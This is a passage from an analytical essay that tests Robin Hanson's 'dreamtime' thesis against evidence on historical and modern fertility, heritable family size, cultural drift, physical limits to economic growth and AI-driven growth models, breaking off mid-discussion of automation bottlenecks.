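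It is harder to show that the rich passed on their habits as well as their money. A rich man's son typically ended up with about half of his father's bequest, counting his bride's dowry, and this could have paid for a large family whatever his character. The advantage also shrank over a generation. The richest men had more than twice as many children as the poorest, but their children had only about 50 per cent more children each than the children of the poorest. Clark finds that rich fathers tended to have rich sons in 72 pairs who both left wills, but sons without property often left none. Twenty of the fathers bequeathed less than £100 each, and £51 on average, while their sons averaged £123. Clark calls the sons' average only slightly higher, but it is more than double, which suggests that many of the poorer sons are missing.

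De la Croix and colleagues raise a different objection, that earlier studies paid too little attention to people who never married or never had children. They calculate the number of surviving children per woman as

share who marry × share of wives who have any children × births per mother × share of children who survive to 15.

Their data come from the registers of 26 English parishes and cover over 300,000 people. Mothers in the upper class (merchants, professionals and gentry) had the most children. But only about 68 per cent of upper-class daughters married, compared with around 80 per cent in the poorer groups, and upper-class wives were more often childless. When de la Croix and colleagues include all four factors, the middle class of traders and farmers has the most surviving children per woman, 0.23 more than the upper class and 0.14 more than the lower class, though the difference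 from the lower class could be due to chance. If these differences were real and lasted ten generations, they would raise the middle class from 13.7 to 23.6 per cent of the population.

This result weakens Clark's claim about the very rich more than his claim about thrift and hard work, which were hardly confined to the gentry. The studies also use different data. De la Croix and colleagues have people's occupations but not their wealth, and for about 60 per cent of people they lack even the father's occupation, while Clark has men's wealth, but only for those with enough property to make a will. Neglect of bachelors cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Clark finds the same link between wealth and children when he counts all men, married or not.

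De la Croix and colleagues' figures for child deaths matter more for the dreamtime thesis. About a quarter of the 48,514 children in their sample died before the age of 15, and the risk was much the same in every class. If poverty had selected against families with maladaptive values by killing their children, the poorer classes should have lost a larger share of their children. The classes in these parishes differed in how many people married and how many children they had, and higher incomes need not weaken selection through marriage and fertility.

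The number of children a couple has can be a misleading guide to how many descendants they will have. In *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) used records of nearly half a million people in Quebec to test whether couples who conceived easily had more descendants in the long run. Couples there normally tried for a child as soon as they married, so the researchers used the random part of the delay between the wedding and the first birth to measure fecundity, the biological capacity to have children. Couples whose first child came after 65 weeks had on average 0.3 fewer children than couples whose first child came after 38 weeks, but 0.4 more grandchildren, 8.4 more great-grandchildren and 15.7 more great-great-grandchildren. The slower couples' children were more likely to survive and marry, married younger and had more education.

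Galor and Klemp, who later published the study as *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, take this as support for Galor and Moav's theory that selection once favoured parents who invested in each child. The data fit the idea that smaller families can leave more descendants in the long run. But a couple who conceive slowly have not chosen to value education, and may invest more in each child only because they have fewer. The delay was also barely heritable, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the parents of the next generation had taken ten weeks longer than average to conceive, inheritance would have made their children less than half a week slower to conceive. Early Quebec was also a frontier with plenty of land, where couples had nearly ten children on average, so its population was hardly at subsistence.

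### Costly customs in poor societies

The English aristocracy provides quantitative evidence that people in a Malthusian economy could hold values that reduced their reproductive success. Clark reports in *Malthus and Darwin* that violence caused 26 per cent of deaths among dukes and royalty between 1330 and 1479. A male aristocrat aged 20 could expect to live another 22 years, compared with about 30 for an ordinary manorial tenant of the same age. Despite its enormous wealth, the aristocracy barely replaced itself from 1480 to 1679. Its numbers began to grow quickly only after 1730, when few of its members still died violently. Warlike values may have won land and titles for some families, but for the class as a whole they seem to have cancelled most of the reproductive benefit of being rich. Aristocrats could maintain such values because some people can live far above subsistence even when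 a society's average income is near it.

The same wills also contain evidence for Hanson's side. Most of the testators lived in a devout part of England that produced many of the Puritan settlers of New England, yet typically left less than 0.5 per cent of their property to the poor. Nearly all of it went to relatives, and some men required their widows to give up their bequests if they remarried, for fear that another man's children would benefit. People in a rich society who leave fortunes to distant strangers behave very differently.

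Celibate religious orders look like a clearer failure of adaptation. The historian G. W. Bernard estimates that about one adult man in fifty in England belonged to a religious order before Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s. The orders had lasted for centuries by recruiting new members. Celibacy may have reduced a family's descendants less than it seems, since a son who entered a monastery did not need a share of the farm, and his brothers could use the land to raise more children.

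The potlatch is harder to judge. At these feasts, chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America gave away or destroyed blankets, canoes and valuable sheets of copper to establish their rank. Rank brought influence and guests were expected to give in return, so the feasts were less wasteful than they look. The most extravagant examples also come from an unusual time. In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere linked the growth of the potlatch among the Kwakiutl to the nineteenth century, when trade was bringing in large quantities of goods and disease was killing much of the population. The Kwakiutl were then closer to a small dreamtime than to the Malthusian limit.

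The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected stronger cases in *Sick Societies* (1992), which disputes the assumption that any long-lived custom must serve some purpose. Among the Marind-anim of New Guinea, many men of the groom's lineage had intercourse with a new bride in the belief that this would make her fertile. The practice instead caused infections that left many women infertile. The Marind-anim kept up their numbers partly by raiding their neighbours and raising the children they captured. The custom could therefore survive as monasteries do, by taking in people born elsewhere, even though it reduced births among those who practised it.

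Edgerton chose his cases because they were harmful, so they cannot show how common such customs were. A harmful custom also need not lower fitness. A painful initiation, for example, may injure everyone who goes through it and still be the only way to marry. But even a few clear cases show that poverty does not reliably remove maladaptive customs. It removes them fastest when the people who hold them lose children as a result, cannot recruit outsiders, and live beside people who are free not to follow them.

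### The size of the escape

The change since the early nineteenth century is far larger than any uncertainty about earlier incomes. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work on historical incomes, provides estimates that allow a rough comparison for the world as a whole:

| | 1820 | 2018 | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 billion | 7.6 billion | about 7-fold | 1.0% |
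| Income per head (2011 dollars) | 1,100 | 15,200 | about 14-fold | 1.3% |
| Total output (2011 dollars) | 1.1 trillion | 116 trillion | about 100-fold | 2.3% |

Earlier estimates of the rise in income per head are smaller. Ashraf and Galor put it at tenfold over two centuries, and Galor and Klemp at twelvefold. Output has continued to grow faster than population since 2018. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion and its growth at less than 1 per cent a year, while the International Monetary Fund estimates that output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year.

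Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity growth rose to 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860, still slow by modern standards, and they attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land rather than to faster invention. Doubling the population reduces output per head by 29 per cent when land has a weight of one half in production, but by only 7 per cent when its weight is one tenth. Population growth therefore cancelled much less of any gain in income, even before families became smaller. If population growth had absorbed all the economic growth since 1820, the world would have had about 100 billion people in 2018, living on the incomes of 1820.

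## Evidence from fertility and cultural change in rich societies

Population has grown much more slowly than output, partly because of the demographic transition. Death rates fall first and the population surges. Birth rates then fall too, in most rich countries to below replacement level. Low fertility is Hanson's best example of behaviour that selection ought to remove. It also helps keep incomes above subsistence, so his forecast depends on how long it lasts.

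### How far fertility has fallen

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if this year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Where few children die, a population replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1. Università Cattolica (2025), summarising a UN report, gives a world rate of 5 in the 1960s and 2.2 in 2024, and says more than two-thirds of the world's people live in countries below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world as a whole has now probably dropped below replacement. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2 because more children die in poor countries.

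The European Union's fertility rate in the table comes from Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026), and Singapore's comes from Aris. The others are UN estimates for 2026, which MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists for the twenty largest economies. Of those twenty, only Saudi Arabia is above 2.1. The last column divides each rate by 2.1 to show how large the next generation would be relative to the current one if the rate lasted and nobody migrated.

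| | Births per woman | Next generation, per 100 people in this one |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.93 | 92 |
| United States | 1.62 | 77 |
| European Union (2024) | 1.34 | 64 |
| Japan | 1.23 | 59 |
| China | 1.03 | 49 |
| Singapore (2025) | 0.87 | 41 |
| South Korea | 0.76 | 36 |

These rates can understate how many children women will eventually have. If women start having children later, births drop for some years even if each woman eventually has as many as her mother did. Women in the United States are still delaying births, and Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports more births among women over 30. But delay explains only part of the decline. According to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), 55 countries and territories had rates below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, largely because women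 were no longer postponing births as quickly, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5.

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson expects our descendants to be baffled that we took "far less than full advantage of the reproductive opportunities our wealth offered". The Hutterites, a farming people of the North American plains who hold property in common, suggest how large those opportunities are. In the 1940s, according to the sociologists Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer, Hutterite women who had finished having children had about ten each.

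Small families might still be adaptive if each child did better as a result, as in early Quebec, where couples who conceived slowly had fewer children but more great-grandchildren. Modern data don't support this. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite a study of men in New Mexico in which the number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to the number of children. They also cite a Swedish twin study in which the genetic influences on numbers of children and grandchildren were identical.

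Wealth is a less convincing explanation for small families than it used to be. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that Europe now has a higher fertility rate than Thailand, and Tokyo a higher one than Mexico City. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest recent falls in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They found that income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation all failed to explain the pattern. If people had small families mainly because wealth protected them from the consequences, the richest should still have by far the smallest families. Thailand and Mexico are far richer than any country was in 1820, so modest wealth may be enough protection. But the pattern looks more like the spread of a way of life that now reaches places before the wealth that once went with it.

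### Heritable fertility

So few children die in rich countries that selection through child deaths has almost stopped, but people still differ widely in how many children they have. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reviews data from several countries and finds that richer people generally used to have more surviving children than poorer people, but began to have fewer around the time of industrialisation. The reversal is clearer for women than for men.

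Whether these differences add up over time depends on whether children resemble their parents in family size. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had. Collins and Page review later studies of twins and families, which mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it, plausibly because family size became a matter of choice and inherited differences in temperament and in the desire for children could then affect it more.

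Heritable fertility tends to rise by itself. Suppose three women have zero, two and four children. The women average two children each, but their children come from families with an average of 3.3 children, counted per child, because four of the six belong to the largest family. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation's average fertility moves 30 per cent of the way from 2 towards 3.3, to 2.4.

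Collins and Page put this calculation into the United Nations' population model, replacing its assumption that fertility in rich countries settles around a long-run average. They assume a spread of family sizes that makes the gap between the two averages exactly one child, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation. Europe's rate was about 1.6 in the early 2010s, and 85 years at that pace would bring it to about 2.45. Their full simulation gives 2.46 by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the UN's version. In their simulation, world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 and is still growing, compared with the UN's 11.3 billion.

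So far fertility has fallen rather than risen. The Eurostat figure of 1.34 is the lowest since its series began in 2001. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute the mechanism, which adds only a tenth of a child per decade, an effect that a cultural change can easily hide. Collins and Page assume that no new way of life will push fertility down further, though they admit that one might, giving virtual reality as one example.

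They also describe a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues (2014) that includes such arrivals. A low-fertility way of life spreads quickly by imitation and lowers the birth rate. Some people still have large families, their share of the population grows, and fertility recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, the recovery may never come, because some of the people who resisted the last one adopt the next. Whether low fertility lasts then depends on whether new cultural reasons to have few children appear faster than resistance to them spreads through selection.

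There is some evidence of that resistance to falling fertility. Using survey data from 40 developing countries, Vogl finds that the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes strengthens late in the fertility transition and works against the decline. Historically, this effect has been small.

### Genetic selection today

Genetic data allow a more direct test. Geneticists add up the small effects of many DNA variants into a polygenic score, which predicts part of a trait such as years of schooling. They check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children. If people one standard deviation above the average score have 5 per cent fewer children than average, the average score falls by 0.05 standard deviations in a generation.

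Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. A woman whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and had her first child about seven months later. For men the difference was 0.054 children. Allowing for the later births, this implies that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years.

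The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education. If the rest behaves the same way, Kong and colleagues estimate that the full effect lowers average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. Over much of the twentieth century, changes in people's surroundings raised measured IQ by about 3 points per decade, ten times the estimated genetic decline.

Schooling itself explains little of the result. Among women who left school at the minimum age, those with high scores still had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects the ability to plan and delay gratification. If so, selection in Iceland is working against the traits that Clark thinks selection spread in England, as Galor and Moav's model predicts for a rich society. People with high scores also lived longer, but a longer life doesn't increase reproduction if the extra years come after the last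 child.

When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, who made up 18 per cent of all the children, they found no link between a woman's score and her number of children. Very young motherhood has since become much rarer in rich countries, so this selection could fade.

American data suggest a longer-lasting pattern. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, tested 68 polygenic scores in 8,827 older white Americans. They measured fertility in three generations by counting the participants' siblings, children and grandchildren. In all three, the scores associated with more education tended to go with fewer children. Their best estimate for intelligence is a loss of about 0.6 IQ points per generation, though they call the calculation a guess. Some traits related to health, such as asthma and depressive symptoms,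 may be changing at least as fast.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022), an earlier study of British data, proposed an economic explanation. Someone with high earning power gives up more income by staying at home with children, but can also afford more of them. The lost earnings should matter most to the poor, so selection should be stronger among them. In the American data, 49 of the 68 scores showed stronger selection among people with below-median incomes. There was no such difference between more and less educated people, and the theory's prediction for younger parents also failed. The income result is still some of the best evidence that wealth weakens selection through births as well as deaths.

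Selection of this strength changes a population only if conditions stay fairly constant. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a Canadian population with stable norms and large families in which selection lowered women's age at first birth by about three years over 140 years. Selection has also favoured early motherhood in modern Europe and the United States, but cultural and economic change outweighed its effect. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that women in these places began having children much later in the second half of the twentieth century.

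### Groups that keep growing

Religious communities with large families show how fast selection could work if children inherited a whole way of life. Eaton and Mayer counted 443 Hutterites in 1880 and 8,542 in 1950, an increase of about 4.3 per cent a year with hardly any converts. The Amish, Protestant farmers who limit their use of modern technology, grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, or about 3.4 per cent a year, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. Some 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults. In Israel, the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, grow by about 4 per cent a year, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

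These groups can also lose children to the majority culture. A group that would grow by 3 per cent a year from births and deaths alone would multiply by 1.03^25, or 2.09, over a 25-year generation. If a fraction q of its children leave for the majority, it multiplies by 2.09 × (1 − q) instead. The last column of the table shows how long a group one-thousandth the size of the majority would take to equal it, if the majority stayed the same size.

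| Children who leave | Growth per generation | Growth per year | Years to equal the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×2.09 | 3.0% | 230 |
| 15% | ×1.78 | 2.3% | 300 |
| 30% | ×1.47 | 1.5% | 450 |
| 50% | ×1.05 | 0.2% | 3,800 |
| 60% | ×0.84 | −0.7% | Never |

The group can lose up to 52 per cent of its children and still grow. But losses near that limit slow its growth so much that the group would hardly matter for thousands of years.

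In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) use this reasoning to dispute forecasts like Collins and Page's. Let F be the average number of daughters born to a woman in the high-fertility group, and p the share of them who adopt her way of life. If no outsiders join, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1, however many more children its members have than everyone else. The population could decline even if children closely resembled their parents.

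Converts to a large-family group don't necessarily stop a population from shrinking. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, women in the group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of those daughters stay in it. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the group. The total population still shrinks by a little over 1 per cent a generation.

Their other objection is that fertility is falling inside the high-fertility groups as well. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, successive cohorts of women had fewer children by age 30. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious American women have more children than other American women, but family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share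 of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57 to 43 per cent over roughly three decades. Even the Hutterites now have roughly half as many children as they did in the 1940s.

When fertility falls, a group must also keep a larger share of its daughters to maintain its size. With 2.09 daughters per woman it needs to keep 48 per cent of them, but with 1.2 it needs to keep 83 per cent.

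Arenberg and colleagues show that population growth is not inevitable, but not that it will stop. A single group that meets the condition for growth for long enough would outgrow everyone else, and the Amish and Haredim meet it comfortably today. Departures may also strengthen a group. If the children most attracted to the outside world leave in each generation, those who remain will be the best able to resist it, and they may raise children who can resist it too. But a low-fertility majority can survive for a long time by recruiting other people's children, as the monasteries did. It would lose that source only if the communities around it learned to keep nearly all their children.

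Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* tests the two positions against history. Hanson finds it suspicious that fertility did not recover during the centuries in which the Greek and Roman empires declined. The parallel is weak because historians know little about birth rates in either empire, but his doubt is notable because his original essay took a rebound for granted.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

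Cultural drift is change in a culture's norms that selection no longer corrects. Hanson now thinks it is a more urgent problem than the delusions he wrote about in 2009. Norms about marriage, work, children and authority used to vary between many small societies. Some starved, lost wars or saw their young people leave, and others took over their land or copied more successful neighbours. In his view, cultures are now fewer and larger, they seldom fail because of peace and wealth, and they change their own norms much faster.

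If a thousand valleys each had their own customary age of marriage and fifty drifted towards marrying at 40, those fifty would slowly empty and families from the other valleys would resettle them. If all the valleys shared one culture, with the same newspapers, schools and celebrities, and that culture drifted towards marrying at 40, no earlier-marrying neighbours would be left to copy or to take over the land.

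A small calculation shows how the causes interact. Suppose random change shifts a norm by one unit up or down in each generation, and selection then removes a fixed share of its distance from the most adaptive value. The norm typically ends up about 1.7 units away if selection removes 20 per cent of the distance, and about 5 units away if it removes 2 per cent. Without selection, the typical distance keeps growing and reaches about 10 units after a hundred generations. Doubling the size of the random steps doubles all these distances.

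In this calculation, weaker selection alone changes norms slowly. Eight generations have passed since 1820, and even with no selection at all, eight random steps of one unit typically move a norm less than 3 units. Changes as fast as the fall in world fertility since the 1960s require larger steps, or steps that all go in the same direction.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson says he failed to notice in 2009 that change within cultures had sped up. He was comparing three long eras, so he treated the present as a single state and did not ask whether things would get worse as it went on. On his new view, things should get worse because errors accumulate.

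Hanson's essays from autumn 2026 continue the theme. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, Hanson (2026) contrasts the modern taste for change with the ancient world's respect for tradition and wariness of most novelty. In *Directed Culture Trials*, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find a gentler way to make cultures adapt.

The revision changes the thesis considerably, because poverty no longer has to return before a culture is replaced. A drifting culture can undermine itself while it is still rich, through low birth rates or some other failure, and a less modern group may then take its place.

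### Objections to cultural drift

Cultures can get feedback without anyone dying. A government that sees a neighbour's pension system collapse can reform its own, and parents can notice that vaccinated children survive. Since 1800, cultural change has cut child deaths from about one in four to fewer than one in a hundred in rich countries, a large gain by Hanson's own biological standard. People adopted clean water and vaccines because they could see the results within a few years. The drift argument is stronger for norms whose effects take generations to appear or go unmeasured, and norms about family size fit that description fairly well.

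Hanson's picture of the past may also be too favourable. Small, poor and fragmented societies kept some very damaging customs, as the Marind-anim did, and selection between whole societies is usually slow. If such selection corrected norms only weakly before 1800, its weakening since then cannot explain much.

The worldwide fall in fertility is ambiguous evidence. Of the 236 national trends that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimated, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off. Independent cultures drifting at random would not nearly all move in the same direction, but a single global culture might, which would fit Hanson's view. The same pattern could also arise if many separate cultures were responding sensibly to the same new conditions, such as reliable contraception, safe childhoods and well-paid work for women. Aris reports that the two economists favour something close to this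 second explanation, in which modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier, though they offer it only as a conjecture.

Low fertility can also be maladaptive without being a mistake. A woman who wants one child and a career in medicine, and gets both, has succeeded by her own standards. Hanson can reply that her preference will become rarer, and he may well be right, but that gives her no reason to change it.

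Not everyone with a small family has freely chosen it. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which nearly one in five expected to have fewer children than they would like. Most respondents considered two or three children ideal. For those who fall short, low fertility is a failure by their own standards, and the remedy would be to remove the obstacles. If everyone had the two or three children they called ideal, fertility would be around replacement or somewhat above it, far below the Hutterite figure of ten.

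Removing the obstacles has proved difficult. Singapore has committed nearly 7 billion Singapore dollars (about 5.5 billion US dollars) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025. Perhaps the money is too little, or comes too late for couples who spent years establishing themselves before they felt ready for children. Or perhaps people sincerely call two children ideal but have fewer when having two would conflict with a career, a larger flat or more time with the first child. In that case, their small families reflect what they value most, despite the larger ideal they report in surveys.

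Hanson could still object that nobody chose the total number of births. Each couple decides only how many children to have themselves, under norms that they inherited and that the people around them enforce, so a society can shrink by half in a generation without anyone having judged that it should. This coordination problem would exist even if every couple decided wisely. It also differs from the delusion that Hanson alleged in his original essay, because a couple can know that their country is shrinking and that one more child of theirs would make no difference.

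## How long growth can outrun population: growth models and physical limits

A rebound in birth rates would threaten incomes only if output then grew more slowly than population. Hanson thinks physical limits will eventually force this. In *This is the Dream Time* he supposes that income doubles only once a century, several times more slowly than now. Over a million years it would double 10,000 times, growing by a factor of about 10^3,010, which he rounds to 10^3,000. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so even if people could use all of them, each atom would have to support about 10^2,940 economies the size of today's.

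### Atoms and doublings

The argument also holds over periods shorter than a million years. After about 232 doublings, an economy would have grown by a factor of 10^70 and would produce as much as today's whole world economy for every atom in the galaxy. The solar system has roughly 10^57 atoms, so an economy would reach the same output per atom there after about 189 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Years to one world economy per atom in the solar system | Years to one per atom in the galaxy |
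|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 19,000 | 23,000 |
| 35 years | 6,600 | 8,100 |
| 15 years | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| 1 year | 189 | 232 |
| 1 month | 16 | 19 |

In *Limits To Growth*, another 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the world economy doubles every 15 years. *This Can't Go On*, by the writer Holden Karnofsky, uses a growth rate of 2 per cent a year for a similar calculation, which gives a doubling time of 35 years.

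Faster growth reaches a given limit sooner. Room for growth that would last a slow economy 23,000 years would last less than two and a half centuries if output doubled every year, and 19 years if it doubled every month. A faster-growing economy would also have fewer atoms to use, because nothing travels faster than light. In 19 years, the economy that doubled every month could not reach anything more than 19 light-years away.

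An economy would reach other limits long before it fitted a world economy onto every atom. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled whenever output did, it would match all of that sunlight after about twelve doublings. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as falls on the Earth, which would allow roughly thirty more doublings. Further growth would require getting more output from each unit of energy or using energy from other stars. Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, also concludes from limits on computation and energy that present growth rates cannot last.

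The exact limit hardly affects how long exponential growth can last. If the true limit were a billion times higher than 10^70, the economy would reach it only 30 doublings later.

### Expansion through space

Settling other stars would not keep exponential growth going. If settlers left the Earth in every direction at the speed of light, after t years they would have reached a sphere with a radius of t light-years and a volume proportional to t³. If matter is evenly spread, their resources would grow at a yearly rate of 3/t, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the rate would drop to about 2/t.

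*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that this growth is only polynomial, whereas an unconstrained population can grow exponentially. A population that grew by just 0.1 per cent a year, a tenth of its average rate since 1820, would outpace the settlers' supply of new matter within 3,000 years. From then on, each person's share of matter and energy would shrink, though it might take a long time to fall to subsistence.

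### Whether value needs matter

Counting atoms may be the wrong way to set a limit on economic value, because value is not a physical quantity. A string quartet uses the same amount of wood and air whether it plays well or badly. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this objection in *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009). He imagines a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine in which whatever the inhabitant thinks happens. He asks why that person's standard of living should not count as infinitely higher than ours.

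Hanson calculates that if present growth lasted 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of about 10^200. Even with one person for every atom in the galaxy, each would have to live 10^140 times as well as people do today. He then imagines a person at subsistence whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person can have either today's average income, about twenty times subsistence, or a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that pays 10^140 times subsistence if every die shows a one. Under the square-root rule, the person should choose the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to make a human choose that way, though he allows that someone might design creatures that would.

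The dice example is less decisive than it looks, because its result depends on assuming that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of income, another common assumption in economics, going from subsistence to 10^140 times subsistence adds only about 108 times as much satisfaction as going to twenty times subsistence. The same person would then refuse any gamble with a chance of winning below about 1 in 108, which is an ordinary level of caution.

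On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that one second of someone's life could be worth as much as a year of the whole world's output. He then imagines a person in every atom of the galaxy living a year of such seconds. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach this total in about 9,000 years, not much longer than the 8,200 years he calculates without this improvement in quality.

For the dreamtime, though, a limit on how many people can be kept alive matters more than a limit on value. An income of 10^140 times subsistence could, by definition, keep 10^140 people alive, but matter and energy limit how many people any income can support, whatever their tastes. Improving a virtual world does not provide food for another child or power for another computer. The improvements Caplan describes resemble the fine cloth in Wu's account of luxuries, which a Malthusian population can keep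 enjoying because it does not raise the number of survivors. Even if Caplan is right that experiences can improve forever, people could still end up with no more food or energy than they need to replace themselves.

### Whether population must keep growing

The physical argument shows that output must eventually stop growing exponentially, but not that incomes must fall. If a population of constant size produces a constant output, everyone can stay as rich as they were when growth ended. Hanson concludes in *Limits To Growth* that "economic growth rates must fall below feasible population growth rates", but population may grow more slowly than it could.

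Population growth has to end too. If the Amish population kept growing by 3.4 per cent a year, it would use up every atom in the solar system in roughly 1,600 years, given that a human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms. Growth could stop because the Amish chose smaller families, because someone stopped them, or because they became too poor to raise more children. Only the last is Malthusian. People in nearly every rich country have already chosen smaller families, and nobody knows whether selection will reverse this.

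There is also a complication on the output side. In the growth models that Trammell and Korinek call semi-endogenous, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so a steady rate of progress needs a growing number of researchers. In the long run,

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of population,

where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up research and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. An estimate for the US economy puts λ/β at about one third. If the world's population peaks this century, progress in such a model will gradually slow. People would not become poorer as a result, but they would be less able to afford a later rise in fertility.

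### How AI could raise the growth rate

AI could remove this dependence on population. At present, machines and workers are complements, so firms cannot grow quickly just by buying equipment. A second oven is of little use to a bakery with one overworked baker. If a machine could also do the baker's job, the bakery could reinvest its profits in both ovens and machine bakers without running short of either.

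Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case, in which machines can do all work, with the equation

Y = AK + BL,

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers and B is the output of each. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1 and the owners reinvest half of the output, the stock of machines grows by half every year, apart from wear and tear. The economy grows exponentially without any new technology. If technology also raises A, the growth rate itself rises.

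Land and other natural resources hold this back, but at first only a little. Let land have a weight of 1 − a in production, and let machines and workers together have a weight of a. When machines can replace workers, and savings are a constant share of output, the long-run growth rate becomes

growth of technology ÷ (1 − a).

Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. With full automation and a resource share of 5 per cent, technical progress of 1 per cent a year would produce growth of 20 per cent a year. Without automation, machines, which receive a third of income, are the only input that can be accumulated, and the same progress produces growth of 1.5 per cent. But the resource share may not stay as low as it is today. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share of income will rise towards 100 per cent as machines multiply, and growth will stop.

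The calculation also depends on technology continuing to improve. Matthew Barnett, in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, expects two phases. While technology is far from its limits, a larger workforce of people and AI systems produces more inventions, which can outweigh the scarcity of land and energy. Near the limits, inventions become rare and no longer outweigh that scarcity. He thinks the first phase must end because even 1 per cent annual productivity growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129.

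In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast machines could multiply with existing technology. He starts with 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, adds the robots and chips needed to replace human labour, and calculates how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. He finds that physical output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that robots could reproduce themselves in about a year with current technology.

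The start would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Energy remains the tightest constraint. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how long each industry needs to produce enough to replace its equipment, including everything its suppliers use. No economy can grow faster than its slowest essential industry allows. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years without fossil fuels.

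AI could also speed up research. The effect depends on the ratio λ/β. If automation affects research but not production, a ratio of one third is too low to sustain exponential growth with a constant population. For computer chips, however, Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5, assuming the industry has not benefited from research elsewhere. They cite an estimate above 1 for AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several industries that benefit from one another's discoveries. When they fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, their simulated economy reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as a forecast of very fast growth until some limit outside the model slows it.

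### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists who doubt these forecasts do so because of bottlenecks. If a hospital could read every scan instantly, patients would still have to wait for a surgeon. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

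(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, extra output of one task is useless without more of the others. At one, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

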